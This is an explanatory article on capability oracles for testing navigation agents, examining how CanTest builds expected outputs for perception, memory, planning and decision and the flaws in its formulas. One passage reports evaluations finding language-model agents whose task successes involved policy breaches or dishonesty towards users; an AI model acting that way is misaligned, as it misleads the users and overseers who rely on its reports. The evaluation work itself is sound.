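# Capability oracles for testing AI agents: how expected outputs are built and how to check them

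## What a capability oracle is and why a pass-or-fail verdict is not enough

A capability oracle is a way of testing one function inside an AI agent, such as perception, memory, planning or choice of action. It consists of an expected output, which is what the function should have produced at a given step, and a rule for comparing that with the actual output. Testers use capability oracles to find out where in an agent a mistake arose, and when. The usual test of an agent shows only whether the agent completed its task.

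### Test oracles and the oracle problem

William Howden introduced the term "oracle" to software testing in 1978. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines a test oracle as a procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour of the system under test. For a program that squares its input i, the oracle only has to check that the output equals i². Most programs have no such formula. A person can judge their outputs, but people are slow and expensive, and a testing tool may generate thousands of inputs. The oracle problem is the difficulty of deciding automatically whether an output is correct. Barr and colleagues point out that researchers have studied it much less than the automatic generation of test inputs.

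Their survey also defines two properties that an oracle can lack, soundness and completeness. Let D be the oracle, and let G be the "ground truth", an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer. D is sound if D(a) implies G(a), so everything D accepts is correct. D is complete if G(a) implies D(a), so D accepts everything correct. In general, no test oracle can be both.

The problem is worse for agents because the same request can lead to different, equally acceptable responses, as Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) observe in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*. A tester therefore often cannot compare the response with a single right answer. For example, two routes to a bedroom may be equally good, and the comparison rule has to accept both while still rejecting a route that leads to the garage.

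A capability oracle therefore needs a tolerance. It reports an error when d(y, y*), the distance between a capability's output y at some step and the expected output y*, exceeds an allowed amount θ. Checking a system partway through is an old idea. In a 1981 passage quoted by the software-testing site DevelopSense, Howden wrote that the output under test may consist of final values or of "intermediate traces of selected variables". An agent's intermediate traces are harder to judge than a program's variables because they may be descriptions of a room or plans for crossing it.

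### A navigation agent and its four capabilities

Agents that follow directions through a building produce traces of this kind. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents CanTest, which tests these agents with a separate oracle for each of four capabilities. The agent receives an instruction in ordinary language, for example to walk from the kitchen to the living room and then go through the green door to the bedroom. It works in a simulated building that it knows only partly or not at all. At each step it receives colour images of the views ahead, to the left and to the right, then moves forward, turns left, turns right or stops.

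Perception turns the images into a description of objects, obstacles and layout, such as a sofa ahead and a green door on the left. Memory adds this description to a record of the places the agent has visited and what it saw there. Planning combines the instruction, the current view and the record into a route, perhaps through the living room to the bedroom. Decision turns the next piece of the route into one of the four actions. The action changes what the cameras show, and the chain repeats.

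Suppose that at step 12 the green door is in plain view, but the perception module reports only a wall and a sofa. Memory now holds a living room without a green door. The agent still has to find one, so the planning module produces a route back into the hallway, and the decision module turns the agent around. By step 40 the agent is at the far end of the building. Someone watching the run would see a wrong turn at step 13 and might start work on the decision module, even though it had followed the plan correctly.

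The numbers in this story are invented, but Chen and colleagues found a very similar real case. An agent stood in front of the mirror that its instruction named as the goal, failed to recognise it, and walked away. Huo and colleagues describe the same pattern in agents built on language models, where one flawed step early in a run causes errors in later steps and the damage may become visible only at the end.

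The missed door also shows that "what the capability should have produced" is ambiguous. Memory correctly stored what it received from perception, but its record of the building is false. The tester has to choose whether to derive the expected output from the capability's input or from the actual building. CanTest mixes the two by checking perception, memory and planning against an outside standard, and decision against the agent's own plan. One missed door can therefore register as an error in three capabilities at once, so a list of errors doesn't by itself identify the cause.

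### Errors and failures

Chen and colleagues distinguish errors from failures. An error occurs when a capability's output at a given step deviates from the expected output. In testing, a deviation counts as an error only if it exceeds the tolerance. A failure is a whole run in which the agent did not complete the task.

A navigation run can fail in two ways:

- The agent stops too far from its target. In symbols, d(p_final, p_target) > δ, where p_final is the agent's last position, p_target the target and δ the permitted distance.
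- The agent uses too many steps. Here t > T_max, where t counts the steps taken and T_max is the limit.

A developer can learn little about the cause from either condition. One agent that Chen and colleagues tested had to walk from one bedroom to another. It reached the second bedroom, lost its record of having started in the first, and left again. Another agent planned such a roundabout route that it ran out of steps on the way. An agent that circles past the same landmarks also runs out of steps, so a developer who sees only "step limit exceeded" cannot tell whether the agent went in circles or took a long route.

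Many errors do not cause a failure. If perception misses the door at step 12 but finds it at step 13, the agent loses only a moment. *LEAF* (2026), a study of whether robots notice and fix their own failures, sorts runs into clean successes, runs in which the robot erred but repaired the error within the first attempt, runs that succeeded only on a second or third attempt, and runs that never succeeded. Its main measure, success on the first attempt, counts both the clean and the repaired runs. This is a sensible way to measure how useful a robot is, but two robots with the same score may differ greatly in how often they err.

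A tester who wants to explain a failure has to find the errors and then work out which ones caused it. Fixing every error an oracle reports could mean weeks of work on deviations that never made the agent fail a task.

### What the final state hides

Most robot benchmarks use an end-state oracle, which examines the final state of the simulated world and returns pass or fail. *MANGO* (Valle, Ali and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to put a black bowl in the bottom drawer of a cabinet and close the drawer. The oracle checks that the bowl is in the drawer and that the drawer is shut. Such checks are popular because they are simple and run automatically.

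The first weakness of pass-or-fail verdicts is that they don't distinguish between kinds of failure. A robot that has to store a bottle in a fridge may be unable to open the door, drop the bottle on the way, or try to put it in before opening the door, and the verdict is the same each time. Partial credit does not necessarily help. *SPECOLA* (2026) examined a bowl-stacking task in which the benchmark gave all six failed runs of one robot model 15 out of 100. Separate scores for each requirement of the task showed that two of the six had failed in opposite ways.

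Passes can mislead as well. In a cabinet-storage task, Valle and colleagues saw a robot leave a bottle outside an open cabinet, then close the door, which pushed the bottle inside. The oracle correctly detected that the bottle was in the cabinet and the door was shut, so it returned a pass. But the robot never placed the bottle in the cabinet, and if the bottle had been a little further from the door, the same behaviour would probably have left it outside. A developer who trusts the verdict has no reason to look at the run.

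Pass-or-fail verdicts can hide large differences in how well a task was done. In *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots*, Valle, Lu and colleagues (2025) had engineers watch and grade 908 successful runs by three robot models. On the task of picking up an object, π0 succeeded in 161 of 500 scenes and SpatialVLA in 191, but the graders rated only 51 of π0's successes as high quality, compared with 132 of SpatialVLA's. A low grade reflects drops, repeated attempts or long delays. Because it covers the whole movement, it does not show that any particular capability went wrong.

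The same study found a more serious problem with the oracle. Some passes were wrong, for instance because the object was already at its destination when the run began. On the task of placing one object on another, a third model, OpenVLA, had six real successes and 13 false passes, so more than two thirds of its passes were false.

Evaluations of software agents have found similar problems. *AgentLens* (2026) identified 122 "lucky passes", runs in which a coding agent produced a correct patch by a poor process. Opus 4.6 had a pass rate of 77.3% and a lucky rate of 18.7%. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) used a stricter standard that includes compliance with policy and honesty towards the user, and classed between 27% and 78% of language-model agents' successes as corrupt. The two sets of figures are not comparable, because a wasteful search for a bug is a very different fault from a breach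 of company policy, but neither fault was visible in the final result.

An end-state oracle can also misjudge the end state itself. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, audited the success checks of 142 simulated robot tasks and found 61 defects in 49 of them. Forty defects let a check pass a run that had not done what the instruction asked, and 21 made a check fail a run that had. Barr and colleagues would call the first group breaches of soundness and the second breaches of completeness. One check was meant to confirm that an object stood on a stand. It tested the object's horizontal position and whether the robot had sent its gripper the command to open, and it returned success with a computer mouse still in the gripper, 21 centimetres above the stand.

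When Song and colleagues repaired the defects and scored the same runs again, up to 9.1% of a robot model's verdicts changed. The rules they repaired were short, handwritten checks on a final state that the simulator reports exactly. A capability oracle has to supply an expected output for each capability at each step, and if it is built automatically, nobody has read those outputs beforehand. There is little reason to expect an unchecked oracle to be more reliable than those rules.

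### What the agent has to expose

A capability oracle works only if the agent exposes its intermediate outputs. To check perception, for example, the tester needs a record of what the agent perceived to compare with what it should have perceived. The navigation agents in CanTest have separate capabilities, and a tester can record or replace the output of each one.

Many recent robots instead use a vision-language-action model, the type that Valle and colleagues test in both studies. The model takes in camera images, an instruction and the state of the robot's body, and produces a short sequence of movements. Each movement is typically seven numbers: three for position, three for orientation and one for the gripper. Perception and planning happen inside the model, and nothing in its output corresponds to "there is a green door on the left". A tester can still check the world after each sub-task,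 as MANGO does when it checks whether the fridge is open or the bottle is in the gripper. These checks show a developer which sub-task went wrong, but not whether the robot failed to see the handle or saw it and reached badly.

Agents built on language models fall somewhere in between. They leave a trajectory, a step-by-step record of the agent's written reasoning, its proposed and actual actions, and the environment's responses. Huo and colleagues argue that many failures can be seen only in this record. However, the record is not divided into perception, memory, planning and decision, so the tester has to decide which parts to treat as the output of each capability.

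Once the outputs are available, two questions remain. The first is where the expected outputs come from. An oracle for planning needs a good route as its expected output, but a program that could find one from the agent's own camera views could replace the planner. Testers usually avoid this problem by using privileged information, which they have and the agent lacks, such as a full map of the building.

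The expected outputs also need to be checked. Even on an accurate map, the expected route may be only one of several good ones, and a recognition model used as the standard for perception may itself miss the green door. A mistaken oracle is arguably worse than none, because it can lead developers to repair a capability that was working. Chen and colleagues test their oracles by replacing the agent's faulty output with the expected one, letting the run continue, and seeing whether the agent now reaches its target.

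## Where the expected outputs come from

CanTest takes its expected outputs from four sources, one for each capability. For perception, an image-recognition model called RAM names the objects in the agent's current view. For memory, CanTest keeps a record of the object names from earlier steps. For planning, a route-finding program with a complete map of the building computes a route to the target. For decision, CanTest uses the next action in the plan the agent made one step earlier.

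Chen and colleagues call RAM and the route-finding program "expert models". Both run automatically, so a tester can check thousands of steps without writing answers by hand. But their answers may be wrong, and the agent may have had no way of finding even a correct one.

### External and conditional references

The references for perception, memory and planning are external, meaning they come from outside the agent. The reference for decision is conditional, meaning it depends on the output of another part of the agent. The same action can be wrong under one kind of reference and correct under the other. For example, an external reference would count the agent's turn away from the missed green door as an error, because the map shows that the agent should have gone forward through it. CanTest accepts the turn because it follows the agent's own plan.

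An external reference tests whether an output fits the actual building, which matters most to anyone who uses the robot. It does not isolate a fault, because a planning module may have produced the best plan possible from a false record of the building. A conditional reference isolates the fault by testing whether a capability did its own job with the input it received, but it does not test whether the result was good. If the plan is bad, a step that follows it still counts as correct, and a step that departs from it counts as an error even if it happens to take the agent through the right door.

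Perception needs an external reference, because nothing comes before it except the camera images. For memory, planning and decision, the tester can choose between an external reference and a conditional one. If all three had conditional references, the missed door would register as a single error, in perception. But conditional references are hard to compute. The tester would need the best route given what the agent believes, and so would have to plan through an imaginary version of the living room that has no green door. With external references, a single accurate map supplies the expected routes for every run in the building. Chen and colleagues accept that the missed door then registers as an error in more than one capability, and they use substitution to find the error that made the run fail.

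### The labels behind the perception oracle

*Recognize Anything* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) presents the Recognize Anything Model (RAM), an image tagger. RAM takes a picture and returns words for the objects, scenes, attributes and actions in it, from a list of 6,449, but it does not return their positions. CanTest also needs bounding boxes, the rectangles that mark where each object is. Chen and colleagues write as if RAM supplied them, but they must come from a second model. Zhang, Huang and colleagues suggest pairing RAM with Grounding DINO, which locates objects named in a text, or with SAM, which outlines objects. Chen and colleagues do not name a second model, so a tester who wants to rebuild the perception oracle has to choose one, and its mistakes become part of the reference.

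RAM itself makes many mistakes. Zhang, Huang and colleagues tested it on 80 common object categories in COCO, a standard image collection. Its precision (the share of its tags that were right) was 82.9%, and its recall (the share of the correct tags that it found) was 66.4%. On ADE20k, which has 150 categories and many small objects, precision was 53.2% and recall was 50.0%. Removing some of the small objects and ambiguous categories raised recall only to 52.2%. The rates may be different in the reconstructed 3D scenes that CanTest uses, but a model that misses half of the correct tags is a poor starting point for deciding which outputs are correct.

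For the green door, RAM's mistakes can have two effects:

- If RAM misses the door and the agent reports it, a correct observation counts as a deviation.
- If both miss the door, the outputs agree, and the oracle accepts perception at the very step where the run went wrong.

The second case is more likely when the agent and the oracle use similar models, and a tester is unlikely to notice it. ApexNav, one of the three agents that Chen and colleagues tested, searches unfamiliar buildings for a named object. It uses Grounding DINO to detect any object outside the COCO categories (Zhang, Du and colleagues, *ApexNav*, 2025). If a tester also takes the expected boxes from Grounding DINO, the same model produces both the agent's detections and the boxes they are checked against.

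Tags also describe a room only crudely. Zhang, Huang and colleagues report that RAM struggles to count objects and to distinguish fine-grained categories. Its tags apply to the whole picture, so "green", "door" and "sofa" could describe a green door or a green sofa. Tags alone are therefore not enough for an instruction that depends on the colour of a door.

A complete list of tags can also include objects that the agent isn't looking for. Before each run, ApexNav uses a language model to list objects that a detector might mistake for the target, then looks only for the target and those objects. An agent searching for a bed may watch for couches and ignore lamps, and a comparison with the full list would count each lamp as a miss. RAM lets users choose which labels to look for, so a tester can restrict the list to objects that the agent is supposed to report.

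The tester also has to decide which of ApexNav's outputs to call perception. The agent combines detections from several views rather than relying on a single one. In one example, it mistook a table for a bed and set off towards it, then gave up the target when the next two views showed no bed. When Zhang, Du and colleagues removed this combining step, the share of successful runs fell from 76.2% to 55.0% on one set of buildings. Single views are evidently wrong quite often, and an oracle that checks each one separately would report every error, including the many that the design already corrects.

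One clear advantage of RAM is that it needs no privileged information, only the image the agent receives. The simulator's object labels would be an alternative, and CanTest already uses the labels in HM3D, its building collection, to write instructions. These labels come with the buildings, but they have gaps. Zhang, Du and colleagues found runs in which ApexNav reached the right object but was still counted as failing because nobody had labelled it. An object can also have a label even when it is too small or distant for anyone to recognise from where the agent stands.

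### Two readings of the memory oracle

The memory oracle reuses the perception labels. At step t, CanTest lists the labels from steps 1 to t − 1 in order and has a language model judge how well the agent's description of its past matches them. If RAM misses the green door at step 12, the reference is wrong for perception at that step and for memory at every later step. The language model's instructions allow the description to leave out details but penalise anything the labels do not support, so an agent that correctly remembers the door may lose marks as if it had invented it.

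A more serious problem is that Chen and colleagues describe the record in two ways. In their main text, the labels come from the "historical route", which most naturally means the path the agent has walked. Their prompt for the language model refers to labels along the "ground-truth route", which could mean the path the expert would have walked. The two paths are the same until the agent leaves the expert's route, after which the two readings can lead to opposite verdicts.

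Suppose the agent has to go from the kitchen to the living room and then through the green door. It takes a wrong turn out of the kitchen and ends up in a bathroom. Its memory correctly records that it left the kitchen, followed a hallway and reached a bathroom with a sink.

If the record follows the agent's own path, it contains the kitchen, the hallway and the bathroom. The memory matches it fully, so the similarity is 1 and the error is 0. If the record follows the expert's path, it contains the kitchen, the living room and the green door. The memory then matches only the kitchen and mentions two places that are not in the record. Under the prompt's scoring instructions, such weak overlap gets a similarity of about 0.2, so the error is about 0.8. With any tolerance between these two errors, the same accurate memory passes if the record follows the agent's path and fails if it follows the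 expert's.

A false memory can pass in the same way. The agent might be standing in the bathroom but "remember" crossing the living room to the green door. That memory would match a record of the expert's path but not a record of the agent's own path.

Most of the evidence favours the agent's own path. The key to Chen and colleagues' drawings of failed runs lists "Historical Route" and "Good Route" separately. Their example of a memory failure, an agent that forgot which bedroom it had started in, makes sense only if the agent's memory is compared with where it actually went. They also define forgetting as the loss of paths or landmarks that the agent had visited. The prompt mentions rooms the agent visited, so "ground-truth" may simply mean that the labels are accurate. But the language model's verdict depends on which list the software inserts into the prompt, and confirming that would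 require the code.

This ambiguity affects most failed runs, which are the ones a tester most wants to explain. These runs leave the expert's route at some point, whereas the two readings agree for runs that stay on it, which usually succeed. If the software uses the expert's path, many of the memory errors it reports will be cases where the agent took a wrong turn and remembered it correctly.

The oracle also assumes that the agent has a memory in words. Mem2Ego, another of the tested agents, comes close, with a list of landmarks that each have coordinates and a short description, such as a spot on the floor near a sink (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *MEM2EGO*). A third agent, MGDM, stores its past as numerical encodings of what it saw, and averages neighbouring entries when the store is full (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Towards Long-Horizon Vision-Language Navigation*). To compare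 such a memory with a list of labels, someone has to translate it into a description, and a bad translation would look like a fault in the agent's memory. Chen and colleagues do not explain how they obtained the descriptions.

### A route from a planner with the whole map

For planning, CanTest uses what Chen and colleagues call greedy pathfinding on the global map. The program also has the target's position, so it can compute an optimal or nearly optimal route. CanTest then measures how far the agent's planned route departs from this one.

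The pathfinder returns only one route, even where several are equally good. Zhang, Du and colleagues also point out that shortest paths often run too close to obstacles. ApexNav therefore weighs safety against distance when it chooses a move, so it may deliberately take a small detour around a table.

The shortest route may also break the instruction. *Language-Aligned Waypoint (LAW) Supervision for Vision-and-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments* (2021) compared the shortest path to the goal with the path that people's instructions describe. The two differed clearly in about 6% of the runs in a standard collection, with a similarity below 0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical. This share may be low partly because the routes averaged only about 10 metres and the collection's designers had built the described paths by joining nearby points with shortest paths.

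The same study trained one group of agents to head straight for the goal and another to return to the described path whenever they strayed. In unfamiliar buildings, 29% of runs succeeded with the first method and 35% with the second. The choice of reference evidently matters, and it may matter more for CanTest's instructions with extra conditions, such as avoiding the stairs. A pathfinder given only a target position may take the stairs, and an agent that obeys the instruction would then depart from the expected route.

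The formula for the planning error compares the agent's plan at step t with the expert's route "from time step t onwards". It also leaves open whether the pathfinder computes that route once, at the start of the run, or again at each step. If it computes the route only once, the agent and the expert are soon in different places. In an example from Zhang, Du and colleagues, ApexNav turned on the spot to look around and didn't start searching for a toilet until step 26. Each forward step covers 0.25 metres, so an expert that walked straight ahead from the start would already be 6.5 metres away. Even a perfect plan from the agent's position would not match the rest of the expert's route.

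The tester can avoid this by computing a new route from the agent's position at every step, which Habitat, the simulator CanTest runs in, can do. But the new shortest route may skip part of the instruction. If the agent has strayed into a hallway that also leads to the bedroom, the pathfinder will send it along the hallway and skip the living room and the green door.

### What the agent could not have known

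All these routes use privileged information, so an agent may be unable to match them however well it plans. The same problem arises in imitation learning, where a system learns to copy an expert. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) calls it the imitation gap: a student has little hope of reproducing a teacher's choices if they depend on information the student lacks.

In a simple example from *IGDrivSim* (2024), an agent has to reach a goal in a maze in as few steps as possible. The expert always knows where the goal is, but the learner can detect it only when it is nearby. The expert walks directly to the goal every time, so it never shows the learner how to search, and a learner trained on these demonstrations performed poorly. When the expert and the learner had the same view of the maze, whether full or partial, the learner quickly found the best strategy.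 *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) also points out that the expert never demonstrates exploration, so copying the expert leads to poor behaviour.

These studies concern training, but an expected output in a test plays the same role as an expert's demonstration. ApexNav's search for a toilet shows how an oracle that uses the map could penalize reasonable exploration. At step 42 the agent detected washing machines, sensibly inferred that a toilet might be close, and explored that area without success. At step 70 it identified a living room ahead, judged it an unlikely place for a toilet, and went right. It saw a probable bathroom at step 142 and found the toilet at step 156, well within its limit of 500 steps. A pathfinder with the map would have gone straight to the bathroom, so an oracle based on it could report a planning error at most of the steps in between.

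The planning error in CanTest therefore combines poor planning with ignorance of the building. It is a reasonable measure of how much a map would help the agent, but a fair measure of the planner only when the agent has already seen what it needs to know, for example when it has passed the bathroom and takes a long way back.

A fairer reference would limit the expert to the part of the building that the agent has seen. The expert would then have to search too, and there may be no single right way to search. Zhang, Du and colleagues compared eight search strategies. Some went to the nearest unexplored area, and others followed clues about where the target might be. Success rates on 1,000 runs ranged only from 72.9% to 76.2%. When different plans work almost equally well, an agent's large departure from one of them is weak evidence of an error.

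MGDM has the opposite problem, because its training makes it resemble the reference. Song, Chen and colleagues trained it partly to copy the actions of Habitat's greedy pathfinder, the same type of expert that CanTest uses. Their system for generating training tasks also uses RAM to label what the agent passes. MGDM's agreement with the oracle may show only that it learned to copy, so it is less informative than agreement from an independently designed agent. Comparing the two agents may also be unfair.

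### Following the agent's own plan

CanTest's decision oracle compares the action the agent chose at step t with the action planned for that step at step t − 1, so it needs neither a map nor a recognition model. The comparison is simple because there are only four actions. The oracle can catch an agent that plans to go left at a junction and then goes right. Chen and colleagues attribute one such failure to "unwarranted autonomy" in the agent's decisions.

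A departure from the previous plan may be justified, though. Suppose the plan from step 20 is to go forward, but the images at step 21 show a chair in the way. The planning module changes the route, and the decision module turns the agent left. The action follows the new plan, but CanTest reports a decision error because the turn contradicts the old one. Comparing the action with the latest plan available when the agent acted would prevent this false report, provided the tester can record exactly when each plan was made.

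The tester must also know what counts as the agent's plan. ApexNav computes a route and then scores the possible moves for progress and safety, so it has both a plan and a separate choice of action. MGDM's language model chooses the next action directly. It receives a written breakdown of the task from GPT-4, but this is not a route through the building.

In Mem2Ego, a vision-language model picks one of several numbered places in the image, and the Habitat simulator's path-following program carries out the movements. If "decision" means turning and moving forward, the decision oracle is testing the simulator. Yet Chen and colleagues attribute 63.4 Mem2Ego failures to decision (the fraction suggests an average over repeated experiments), which is similar to the number for the other agents. They may have counted the choice of a place as the decision, but then it is unclear what they used as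 the plan. Without an explanation of how they divided each agent into capabilities, a developer cannot tell which part of Mem2Ego to repair.

### Buildings without an expert model

Chen and colleagues tested CanTest only in simulation, where the map is complete and the agent's position is known exactly. For buildings without a ready-made expert, they propose two substitutes. A program can compute shortest paths on a reconstructed graph of the building, and people can label the objects in the agent's views.

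The accuracy of a reconstructed graph depends on the measurements used to build it. If they come from the robot's own cameras, a door that the robot missed may also be missing from the graph, and the oracle will mark a route that avoids the door as correct. A graph built from a separate survey is less likely to contain the same errors, but someone has to pay for the survey and repeat it when the furniture moves.

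People can judge objects that RAM misses, but labelling by hand takes a lot of work. The tasks that Song, Chen and colleagues designed for MGDM average about 150 steps, with three views at each step, so labelling one run completely would mean examining some 450 images. Chen and colleagues suggest asking people to check only the most important objects and points on the route. This takes much less work, but the tester has to guess in advance which objects will matter.

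Another proposal is to train new oracles on records from real robots, including human demonstrations and corrections. Such an oracle could run without a map, but it may bring back the imitation gap. A person who knows the building will walk straight to the bathroom, and an oracle trained on that person's demonstration will give that direct route as the robot's expected output.

Even the decision oracle needs changes on a real robot. When Zhang, Du and colleagues moved ApexNav to a wheeled robot, they replaced its fixed set of actions with continuous movements. With continuous movements, the planned and actual paths will almost never match exactly, so the tester has to decide how large a difference to allow.

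| Capability | Source of the expected output | Information needed | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | RAM's labels, with boxes from a second model | The agent's camera images | Missing or wrong labels, or objects the agent had no reason to report |
| Memory | Labels recorded at earlier steps | Earlier images and the route walked | Old labelling mistakes, or a record of the expert's route instead of the agent's |
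| Planning | A route from a greedy pathfinder | The full map and the target's position | Demands knowledge the agent lacks, or rejects another good route |
| Decision | The next action in the agent's previous plan | The agent's plan | Accepts a faithful step in a bad plan, or rejects a sensible change of course |

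## Measuring how far an output is from the expected one

CanTest calculates a number for how far the agent's actual output is from the expected one. Chen and colleagues call this number the error and write it as ε. Each capability has its own formula for ε because object labels, descriptions of the past, routes and single actions have no common unit.

### Labels and boxes

The perception error at step t is

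ε_p = (1/N) × Σ (L_n − O_n)

The sum runs over the N objects detected in the current view. L_n is the difference in meaning between the agent's label for object n and the expected label. A language model scores this difference from 0 (same meaning) to 1 (contradiction). O_n is the overlap between the agent's bounding box for object n and the expected box.

Intersection over union (IoU) is a standard measure of overlap, equal to the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that don't overlap score 0. The score falls quickly as matching boxes move apart. Suppose the expected box around a door is 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, and the agent's box is the same size but 50 pixels to the right. The boxes share 10,000 pixels and together cover 30,000, so the IoU is only 0.33.

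In the following example, the agent detects three objects. The label distances come from Chen and colleagues' instructions to the language model, and the overlaps are invented.

| Expected label | Agent's label | Label distance | Box overlap | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofa | Couch | 0.00 | 0.8 | −0.80 |
| Dining table | Table | 0.10 | 0.5 | −0.40 |
| Refrigerator | Cabinet | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.50 |

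The differences add up to −0.70, so the error is about −0.23. The error can range from −1, when every label and box is perfect, to 1, when every label contradicts the expected one and no boxes overlap. Adding 1 and dividing by 2 puts the error on a scale from 0 to 1, where it is about 0.38. Chen and colleagues rescale errors to this range when using them to choose new test cases, but do not give the conversion.

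An average error can be low even when the agent makes a critical mistake. Suppose the agent detects a sofa and a table perfectly but labels the green door "window", with a box overlap of 0.9. The instructions set the distance between "door" and "window" to the maximum of 1.00, so the door contributes 0.10 and the other two objects contribute −1 each. The rescaled error is 0.18, less than half that of the example in the table, even though the agent has detected no door to walk through.

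If the agent misses the door, the result depends on whether N counts the agent's detections or the expected objects, which Chen and colleagues do not specify. If N counts detections, the door is left out of the sum, and the perfect matches for the sofa and table give a rescaled error of 0. If N counts expected objects, the door has an overlap of 0 and an empty label, for which the instructions set a distance of 0.80, so the rescaled error is 0.30. A tester who rebuilds this oracle should count the expected objects, and also needs a rule for pairing them with the agent's detections, because the formula only works on objects that are already paired.

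Chen and colleagues call their measure a "weighted" IoU, but the formula contains no weights. The word may come from *MoDitector* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), an earlier method for testing self-driving systems. It multiplies each overlap by (D − d)/D, where D is the range within which the car should detect objects and d is the distance to the object, so closer objects count for more. An indoor test could instead give more weight to the objects named in the instruction, so that detecting an unrelated sofa would not make up for missing a door the instruction mentions.

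### Comparing two routes

The planning error is

ε_pl = 1 − nDTW(τ_pl, τ_gt)

where τ_pl is the route that the agent plans at step t, and τ_gt is the expert's route from step t onwards. The subscript gt stands for "ground truth". The comparison uses normalized dynamic time warping (nDTW), a measure introduced by Ilharco, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *General Evaluation for Instruction Conditioned Navigation using Dynamic Time Warping*.

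Dynamic time warping (DTW) treats each route as a list of points and pairs the points of one list with those of the other. The two starting points must form a pair, and so must the two end points. In between, one point may pair with several points on the other route, but the pairing cannot skip a point or go backwards. The DTW distance is the smallest total distance between paired points of any allowed pairing. Because the pairing follows the order of the points, a route that visits the right rooms in the wrong order gets a high DTW distance.

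Ilharco and colleagues turn this total into a score between 0 and 1:

nDTW(R, Q) = exp(−DTW(R, Q) / (|R| × d_th))

R is the reference route, Q is the route under test, and |R| is the number of points in the reference. The threshold d_th is the distance from the target within which a run counts as a success. Identical routes have a DTW of 0 and a score of 1, and the score approaches 0 as the total distance grows.

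Suppose the expected route has five points in a straight line, 2 metres apart. The agent plans a route with the same start and finish that goes around a table, so its three middle points are each 2 metres to the side of the expected ones. The distances between matching points add up to 0 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 0 = 6 metres. With a threshold of 3 metres, nDTW is exp(−6/(5 × 3)), or about 0.67, and the planning error is 1 − nDTW, or about 0.33.

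Suppose the plan follows the first four points exactly but ends 6 metres from the target. The total is again 6 metres and the error is again 0.33, the same as for the harmless detour, but an agent that followed this plan would stop at twice the permitted distance from the target and fail. Ilharco and colleagues also define a stricter score, SDTW, which equals nDTW if the route ends within the threshold and 0 if it does not. With SDTW, this plan would have an error of 1, while the detour would still have an error of 0.33. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) lists both scores among its evaluation measures.

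The planning error also depends on several settings that Chen and colleagues leave open:

- **The threshold.** Ilharco and colleagues used 3 metres in their simulated buildings, as does *Data-Centric Recursive Self-Improvement for Navigation via Policy-Synchronized Language-Action Dual Bootstrapping* (2026). With a threshold of 1 metre, the error for the detour would rise from 0.33 to 0.70.
- **The spacing of the points.** Dividing by |R| adjusts for the number of points in the reference but not in the plan. If the agent records two extra points along the same detour, halfway between the three middle ones, the total rises to about 10.5 metres and the error to 0.50. Sampling both routes at equal spacing avoids this.
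- **The order of the routes.** Ilharco and colleagues put the reference first, whereas Chen and colleagues put the agent's plan first. If their software divides by the length of whichever route comes first, the seven-point plan has an error of 0.39 instead of 0.50.
- **The type of distance.** In a straight line, a point in the hallway may be half a metre from a point in the living room, with a wall between them. Walking distance would place them far apart. It is the better choice indoors, though it takes more computation.

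There is good evidence that nDTW matches people's sense of how closely a robot has followed a route. Ilharco and colleagues showed people sets of five paths and asked which they would prefer if they had told a robot to take a given reference path. nDTW agreed with people's rankings better than the final distance from the goal did in 254 sets, and worse in only nine. But CanTest's agents receive an instruction in words and never see the expert's route, so a person would not necessarily call a plan with a low score bad.

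### Memory and decision

The memory error is

ε_m = 1 − ‖M_t − VA_gt(1, …, t − 1)‖_L

where M_t is the agent's description of its past at step t, and VA_gt(1, …, t − 1) is the list of expected labels from all earlier steps, in order. VA stands for "visual annotation", and the subscript L means that a language model computes the value between the bars. This value is a similarity, from 0 for a memory that is unrelated to the record or contradicts it to 1 for one that is fully consistent with it.

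The decision error is

ε_d = 1 − ‖D_t − D_pl‖

where D_t is the action the agent chose and D_pl is the action its previous plan contained for that step.

The formula works only if the double bars around the subtraction denote a match, with 1 for the same action and 0 for different ones. The error is then 0 when the agent follows its plan and 1 when it does not. Double bars normally mean a distance, but with that reading two identical actions would have a distance of 0 and therefore an error of 1.

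Chen and colleagues use the same bars for L_n in the perception formula. They call that value a similarity but instruct the language model to return a distance, and only a distance makes sense. With a similarity, a completely wrong label on a perfectly placed box would score 0 − 1 = −1, the best possible result. The bars therefore mean a distance for perception, a similarity for memory and a match for decision. If a programmer gave them a single meaning, at least one oracle would give better scores to wrong outputs.

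### A language model as the measuring instrument

Two of the four errors depend on a language model's judgement. For labels, the model's instructions contain a rubric, a scale with a description and examples for each level:

| Distance | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | Same meaning | Sofa and couch |
| 0.10 | Same object, small difference in wording | Dining table and table |
| 0.30 | Same broad category, with a difference that could matter | Armchair and chair |
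| 0.60 | Related but different categories | Cabinet and refrigerator |
| 0.90 | Unrelated categories | Bed and microwave |
| 1.00 | Explicit contradiction | Door and window |

Some boundaries are unclear. A dining table is a kind of table and an armchair is a kind of chair, but one pair gets 0.10 and the other 0.30. If the agent reports "door" where the expected label is "green door", either value is defensible, because the rubric gives 0.10 to "wooden chair" and "chair" but 0.30 to differences in attributes that could matter. The language model receives only the two labels, not the navigation instruction, so its score cannot reflect that the colour matters here.

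The fixed penalty for missing labels also has odd effects. The distance is 0.80 if either label is empty or "unknown", so an agent that reports a refrigerator as "unknown" gets a higher error than one that wrongly calls it a cabinet. This may be unfair to a cautious agent, since a false landmark can mislead the planning module more than a missing one. But if both labels are unknown, the distance is 0, the same as for a perfect match.

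For memory, the rubric has five levels: 1.00, 0.80, 0.50, 0.20 and 0.00. Its examples are scored more strictly than its rules require. One description correctly reports a walk from the kitchen to the living room and a sofa there, but scores 0.90 instead of 1.00. Another correctly mentions a hallway and a table but scores 0.70, apparently because it omits many other objects, although under the rules the model should not penalize summaries for omitting minor details. An accurate memory can therefore have an error of 0.10 or 0.30.

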